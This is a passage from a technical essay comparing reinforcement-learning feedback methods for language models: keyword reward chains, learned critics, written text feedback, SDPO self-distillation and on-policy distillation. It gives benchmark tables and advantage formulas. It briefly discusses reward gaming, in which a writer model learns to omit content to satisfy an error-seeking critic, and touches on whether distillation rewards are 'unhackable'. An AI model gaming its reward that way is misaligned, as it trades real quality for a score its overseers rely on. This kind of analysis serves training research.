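| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Critic trained with the writer | 21.6 | 4.8 |

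A critic that only looks for errors encourages the writer to leave things out. A keyword chain could offset this by rewarding coverage, and because the chain ignores errors, the critic's most damaging objection could serve as the gate.

The critic is useful only if the validator can settle its objections. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell slightly below its starting level. A validator can check a birth date against Wikipedia, but it has no such source for whether advice about a career change is wise. A designer could use the method for the facts in an open-ended answer but would need another method for the rest.

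An experiment to settle this choice could compare a fixed chain, a chain with links added in stages, and a fixed chain with a critic, giving each the same amount of compute. It would have to run long enough for a fixed chain to fail, probably at least several hundred steps. The original RLVRR runs were probably shorter than one stage of Motwani and colleagues' schedule. A panel of judges not used in training would have to grade the outputs, because training rewards are no longer comparable once the links change.

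### Should the feedback be a number at all?

If an answer lacks a date, a reader can write "you left out the date", while a reward chain detects the same fault and lowers the score slightly. Several methods instead train on the written comment or have another model assess every token.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* trains models with written criticism. The model answers a prompt, a critic comments on the answer, and the model writes a second answer after seeing the comment. Users won't supply these comments later, so the model must learn to work without them. One method trains it to write the improved second answer from the original prompt alone. Each second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers pass and all eight second answers pass, each second answer has an advantage of 1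 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO normally compares the second answers with each other, which would give each an advantage of 0. Another method trains the model to predict the critic's comments, which teaches it to recognise its own mistakes.

The table gives results for a model with 8 billion weights. LitBench and WritingBench test writing on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | Logic puzzles | LitBench | WritingBench |
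|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO with rewards only | 37.3% | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Learning the second answer | 80.2% | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Predicting the comments | 88.0% | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Written feedback clearly helped, including on the open-ended tasks that chains are meant for. The gain was smaller on WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing the model had not practised. In a further test on puzzles and mathematics, the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence that only marked the answer as correct or incorrect. This worked less well, so the content of the comments mattered. But the critic had 235 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the model being trained, so some of the gain may come from knowledge passed on in its comments.

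Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without a larger model. Their method, SDPO, lets the model write an answer, then shows it the feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, and recomputes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of a token y_t is

A_t = log(π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where x is the prompt, f the feedback and y_<t the answer up to that point. In one example, a user wants the numbers up to n, and the model's program includes n itself. The feedback is "Don't include n". If this lowers the probability of the faulty token from 0.9 to 0.3, the token's advantage is log(1/3) ≈ −1.10, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage close to 0.

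SDPO solved 48.8% of recent programming problems, while an improved version of GRPO solved 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same value. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Both the content of the feedback and the credit for individual tokens therefore seem to help.

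SDPO needs a model that can make use of feedback. It only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO with the same programming benchmark and model, and it led GRPO by only 1.7 points, 47.3% to 45.6%. Its performance collapsed on hard mathematics and with base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while GRPO kept working. Li and colleagues also trained the model to interpret the feedback. This raised the programming score to 49.6% and delayed the collapses, but did not prevent them.

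A reward chain could supply feedback for SDPO, since the software can identify which keywords are missing. But in a similar experiment, Zhu and colleagues' model got worse when it learned to imitate the predictions it had made when given a rubric.

On-policy distillation uses a stronger teacher model and needs no written feedback. The student writes the rollout, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. As Thinking Machines describes it, a token's advantage is

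A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. In one example, the question is how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student answers with plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin this wrong line of thought. It does not penalise the wrong answer at the end, which follows naturally from the earlier tokens, whereas a final reward would.

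On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models, in which a small model started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines used distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. These figures don't include the compute used to train the teacher.

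Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. That protects against tricks the teacher would avoid, but the student also learns the teacher's faults. The method is also of little use to a company training its strongest model, because that model has no better teacher.

Each method needs something during training that a keyword chain does not.

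| Method | What it needs for every rollout |
|---|---|
| Keyword chain | a text search |
| Written feedback | a capable critic and often a second answer |
| SDPO | feedback that the model can understand, and one more pass through the model |
| On-policy distillation | a stronger teacher that can give the probability of each token |

RLVRR also relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, but only to generate text before training. On-policy distillation needs the probabilities that the teacher would assign to the student's answer. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't let customers compute these, so those models can't be used as teachers.

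The cleanest test would present the same information in two forms. For each rollout, the software could list the missing keywords and failed style checks. One run would average these results into a reward, as RLVRR does, and another would give the model the list as written feedback and train it with SDPO. If the second run did better, turning the list into a number would explain the gap. If they did equally well, improving the chain would probably help more than changing how its results reach the model. A third run, with comments from a capable critic instead of the list, would show how much the keywords leave out.
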